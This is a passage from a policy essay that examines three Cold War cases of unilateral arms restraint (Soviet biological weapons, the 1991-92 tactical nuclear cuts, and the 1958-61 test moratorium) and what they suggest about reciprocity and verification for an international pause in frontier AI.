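Outsiders learned the truth from a defector in October 1989, about 18 years after the decision. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and in 2006 researchers obtained Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992. The papers on the original decision were still secret when Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the programme with Leitenberg, published *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016). He had to reconstruct the motives largely from interviews with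 scientists who were not cleared to know them.

Zilinskas traces the expansion to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, feared that Soviet biology would fall hopelessly behind after the party had suppressed genetics for decades. He reportedly said that the party would pay for one weapon but not for ten medicines, though he may never have said it. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had to defend it against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless.

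Nixon's decision could have helped either side of that argument. Zilinskas suggests it may have encouraged the sceptics, because the Americans had concluded that biological weapons had little military use. But Smirnov probably argued that Nixon was lying and had moved the work to universities and private companies.

All the former Soviet weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended compulsory briefings where the KGB told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found this crude. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the claim about the United States was false, but military intelligence routinely exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons. Soviet readers also assumed that American publications worked like Soviet ones. A US Army journal printed an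 article on "ethnic weapons" in 1970, and in the Soviet press such an article would almost always have had official approval.

American intelligence had given Moscow another reason for suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed it false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year.

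Historians disagree about how much this mattered:

- Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, raised the question in *Polyakov’s Run* (2000), whose subtitle asks whether the Americans were "a little too clever". Zilinskas reports that Garthoff also found a reference to a Soviet decree of August 1967 that ordered preparations to match the American programme. That decree came two years before Nixon's announcement, when the American programme was real.
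- Leitenberg and Zilinskas's joint history of 2012 called the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They thought it might have led to a large expansion of work on anthrax in particular, as Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports.
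- Two years later Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He relied on interviews with former officials and scientists, and noted that the Central Committee papers never mention the deception.

These positions are compatible, because a false report could have increased anthrax production without causing the wider decision. Leitenberg has little evidence for the wider claim, though. The papers he cites begin 15 years after the decision, and many of the people who might have known the reason for it were dead or silent. The deception also isn't needed to explain the decision, since the Soviet programme dated from 1928 and had ambitious sponsors.

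It is just as hard to settle whether Moscow exploited American restraint. Zilinskas argues that Soviet generals saw an advantage in secret weapons that nobody else could prepare for. He also repeats a remark attributed to Leonid Brezhnev in 1971, that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" and keep building weapons. The remark does not mention biology and is second-hand, so it is weak evidence by the tests for reports of private deliberations. The better-supported motives, fear of American science and competition for money, would have existed even if Nixon had announced nothing. In the two-country game, Soviet officials who believed the KGB thought their rival had almost certainly not stopped.

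### Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range land missiles, roughly 2,000 in all. He also took bombers off alert and removed tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use on or near a battlefield, from ships and naval aircraft. He did this without a treaty and invited Moscow to take similar steps.

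Bush had called Mikhail Gorbachev that morning. The White House transcript, *Telcon with Mikhail Gorbachev, President of the USSR* (1991), records Gorbachev checking that the Americans were acting unilaterally. He said he could answer only in principle, but that his answer was positive. He also asked whether the plan covered nuclear tests and other nuclear powers, and Bush said it did not.

Eight days later Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would match the American pledge to destroy nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and would destroy its nuclear mines as well. He promised to cut strategic warheads to 5,000, below the 6,000 allowed by a treaty the two countries had just signed, and to stop nuclear tests for a year. Some Soviet cuts went further than the American ones, according to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid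 Soviet cuts* (2016). After the Soviet Union broke up, Bush announced more cuts on 28 January 1992. Yeltsin replied the next day. He confirmed Gorbachev's promises and said Russia would also destroy a third of its naval tactical warheads and half of those for air defence and tactical aircraft.

Nobody could check much of this. The Director of Central Intelligence's memorandum *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (November 1991) put the Soviet stockpile at 7,500 to 15,000 tactical warheads at 146 sites, and projected that Moscow would destroy 4,000 to 9,000 of them. With the starting stock uncertain by a factor of two, counting what remained was nearly impossible. Neither side asked for inspections. The American negotiator, Reginald Bartholomew, offered only to keep Moscow informed of American schedules and asked for the same in return.

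The strategic promises were also hard to interpret. Gorbachev said he would take 503 intercontinental missiles off alert, but the figure included some the Soviet military had already deactivated, according to an American intelligence brief published on The Black Vault, a site for declassified files. American officials later questioned whether Russia had finished destroying its army's warheads.

American analysts thought Gorbachev agreed so quickly mainly for political reasons. He wanted to look like a reliable partner after the failed coup of August 1991, and he feared that the Soviet republics would keep the nuclear weapons on their soil. The weapons had also lost much of their purpose, because the Soviet army had planned to use them in an advance into Western Europe and was now withdrawing from Eastern Europe. A Soviet paper of 19 October estimated that the whole package, including troop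 cuts, would save about 11 billion roubles, according to a translation by the National Security Archive, an American research institute.

The American motives were similar. According to the NTI, a nuclear-security non-profit, the Pentagon's Joint Staff had already recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells, which were expensive, troublesome and largely obsolete now that conventional weapons were accurate. The naval withdrawals followed an idea that Gorbachev had proposed at the Malta summit in 1989, according to the National Security Archive, so Bush was partly responding to an earlier Soviet move.

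Reciprocity stopped where the two sides' interests differed. Bush wanted to eliminate land-based missiles with several warheads, the strongest part of the Soviet arsenal. At talks in Moscow on 6 October, General Ladygin objected that this would turn a rough balance in strategic warheads into an American lead of 2 to 1. The Soviet delegation proposed eliminating all naval tactical weapons and putting air force bombs into central storage. Bartholomew wanted to keep some of the naval weapons and said the Pentagon would receive the storage proposal "without much joy", according to the National Security Archive's *Record of the Main Content of Consultations* (1991).

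Historians published the telephone transcript in 2012, and the Pentagon released most of the intelligence memorandum in 2016. It therefore took 21 to 25 years to establish in detail what officials had thought, even though relations were good and the Soviet state had collapsed.

Gorbachev's character and his relations with Washington do not easily explain his conduct in these two cases. According to Leitenberg, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed him to close the biological weapons programme on as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991. He knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it. A few months later he gave up thousands of nuclear warheads in eight days. Giving up the warheads earned him praise because everyone knew they existed, while giving up the biological weapons would have meant admitting to two decades of treaty violations. Soviet generals also habitually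 lied to him about biological weapons, and he could not risk another fight with them.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and asked the United States and Britain to follow. It gave up little at first, because it had just finished a long series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one.

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials thought America needed nuclear tests to stay ahead, but President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, saw that a halt would improve the country's image. As early as 1954 Eisenhower had told his advisers that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot", according to the National Security Archive. In August 1958 the United States and Britain offered to stop testing for a year once talks on a treaty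 began. They finished their own tests first, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn. From early November none of the three tested.

The moratorium lasted almost 34 months without a treaty. On the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. Time magazine reported that Nikita Khrushchev had vowed for months not to be the first to resume, and that the first explosion came 49 hours after the announcement. The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests that autumn, including the most powerful explosion ever set off, on 30 October.

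Khrushchev said on 9 September that he had ordered the new tests "with an aching heart" because Western governments were threatening war over his plans for Germany, according to Realtime1960s, a website that retells the news of the decade. A later account by Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, casts doubt on this. Khrushchev had told a meeting of scientists about the tests in July 1961, about two weeks before President Kennedy gave a speech announcing a military build-up over Berlin. When Sakharov objected, Khrushchev angrily replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to such people, according to sakharov.space, a website about the physicist. The quarrel over Germany had begun before the meeting, so it may have influenced the decision, but Khrushchev did not suddenly change his mind in response to Western threats that August.

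Sakharov's memoirs appeared in 1990, 29 years after that meeting. On the American side, *Hydronuclear Experiments* (1987), by Robert Thorn and Donald Westervelt of the Los Alamos laboratory, described secret experiments there during the moratorium that used real bomb material but released almost no nuclear energy. Eisenhower had approved them because he did not consider them tests, though a Soviet official who learned of them in 1960 might have.

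The end of the moratorium hurt the United States mostly because Moscow had secretly prepared for it. American intelligence learned of the announcement shortly beforehand, and the White House began drafting a reply, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. But the warning came too late for the United States to match the Soviet tests. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later. The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. By then American officials believed that Soviet weapons were almost as sophisticated as their own, as Time's *The Atom* reported. It's impossible to say how much the moratorium contributed to that progress, since both sides would presumably have kept testing without it.

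The United States tried restraint again after that failure. In June 1963 Kennedy promised that it would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Less than two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones. Followers of Charles Osgood often cite this sequence as an example of the method he had published the year before, in which one side takes small steps and invites the other to reciprocate.

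### What the cases have in common

| | Biological weapons | Tactical nuclear weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mover | United States | United States | Soviet Union |
| How visible compliance was | Hardly: a weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory | Partly: no inspections, and a very uncertain starting stock | Well for large explosions, badly for preparations |
| What the weapon was thought to be worth | Little in Washington; Soviet officers disagreed | Less and less on both sides | A great deal on both sides |
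| Relations | Improving | The best in decades | Mixed in 1958, bad by 1961 |
| Cost to the first mover | Small while it had nuclear weapons | Small | Small at first |
| Result | The rival signed a treaty and broke it | The rival matched the cuts in eight days | The rivals joined; the first mover broke the halt |
| Time until good inside evidence | 18 years, and incomplete | 21 to 25 years | 29 years |

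How much each side still wanted a weapon fits these cases better than good relations or verification do. Both sides cut weapons they no longer wanted, but they argued about missiles with several warheads, which one side still wanted. Good relations did not guarantee reciprocity, since the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme as détente was beginning. Verification does not explain the results either, since Moscow met most of its 1991 promises without inspections and ended the test moratorium openly.

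Three cases with the same two countries can't show which condition mattered most, but they suggest that the other side reciprocates most readily when the first mover gives up something that is losing value to both. That is discouraging for a pause in frontier AI, which most governments expect to become more valuable.

### Whether the lessons carry over to AI

Amodei used the SALT agreements as his model for a speed limit on self-improving AI. The first, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, which each side could count from satellites. Both sides then put more warheads on each missile. A limit on computing power could have the same weakness, because developers would look for ways to get more capable models from the computing power they were allowed.

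The case for using such precedents is strongest on verification. Mauricio Baker, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), argues that the most advanced AI depends on thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could physically check. He thinks enough preparation, including ways to check how a company has used its chips without exposing its secrets, could reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. The Biological Weapons Convention shows why this work would have to come first, since its negotiators left out inspections in 1972 and nobody managed to add them later.

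*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, compares past weapons bans that worked with bans that failed. They argue that success depends on how useful a weapon is, how horrible people find it, and whether states can agree on a clear limit and verify it. A ban on all military AI fails on those criteria, but they think narrower limits might succeed. Biden and Xi's promise in Lima to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons is one such limit.

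The most serious objection concerns AI's commercial uses. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that a technology with civilian uses is hard to control when those uses are hard to distinguish from military ones and the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then need extensive access, which governments refuse because it would expose other secrets. AI meets both conditions. Nuclear artillery shells met neither, and they had no commercial customers, so Bush could withdraw them without any company losing money. An AI pause would reduce companies' revenue and economic growth in their countries.

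The Soviet biology case resembles AI more than the nuclear cases do. Civilian institutes gave the weapons programme both a purpose and cover, and the field's leading scientist won funding by warning that the Americans were ahead. Chinese developers have the same incentive to tell Beijing that a Western pause is a trick. The Soviets also suspected that American work had moved into private companies. That suspicion would be harder to dispel for AI, because private companies already develop frontier AI. When OpenAI halted training for eleven days in 2026, Beijing had no obvious way to confirm the halt independently.

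AI is also easier to watch in some ways. Anyone can test a Chinese model once a company releases it, whereas nobody outside the Soviet Union could buy a sample of its anthrax. A large training run also needs far more electricity and equipment than a laboratory growing bacteria. But outsiders can learn little about unreleased models from released ones, just as they could learn nothing in 1961 about the tests Khrushchev was preparing from the absence of explosions.

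A leader may also promise restraint that his own officials don't carry out. Yeltsin told Bush and the British prime minister in 1992 that he would abolish the biological programme, but he left the officers who ran it in their posts, and Russia's three main military laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014. Xi controls the PLA much more firmly than Yeltsin controlled the Russian army, but a foreign government would still want to know which Chinese officials and companies would have to carry out a promise to pause, and what they would lose by doing so.
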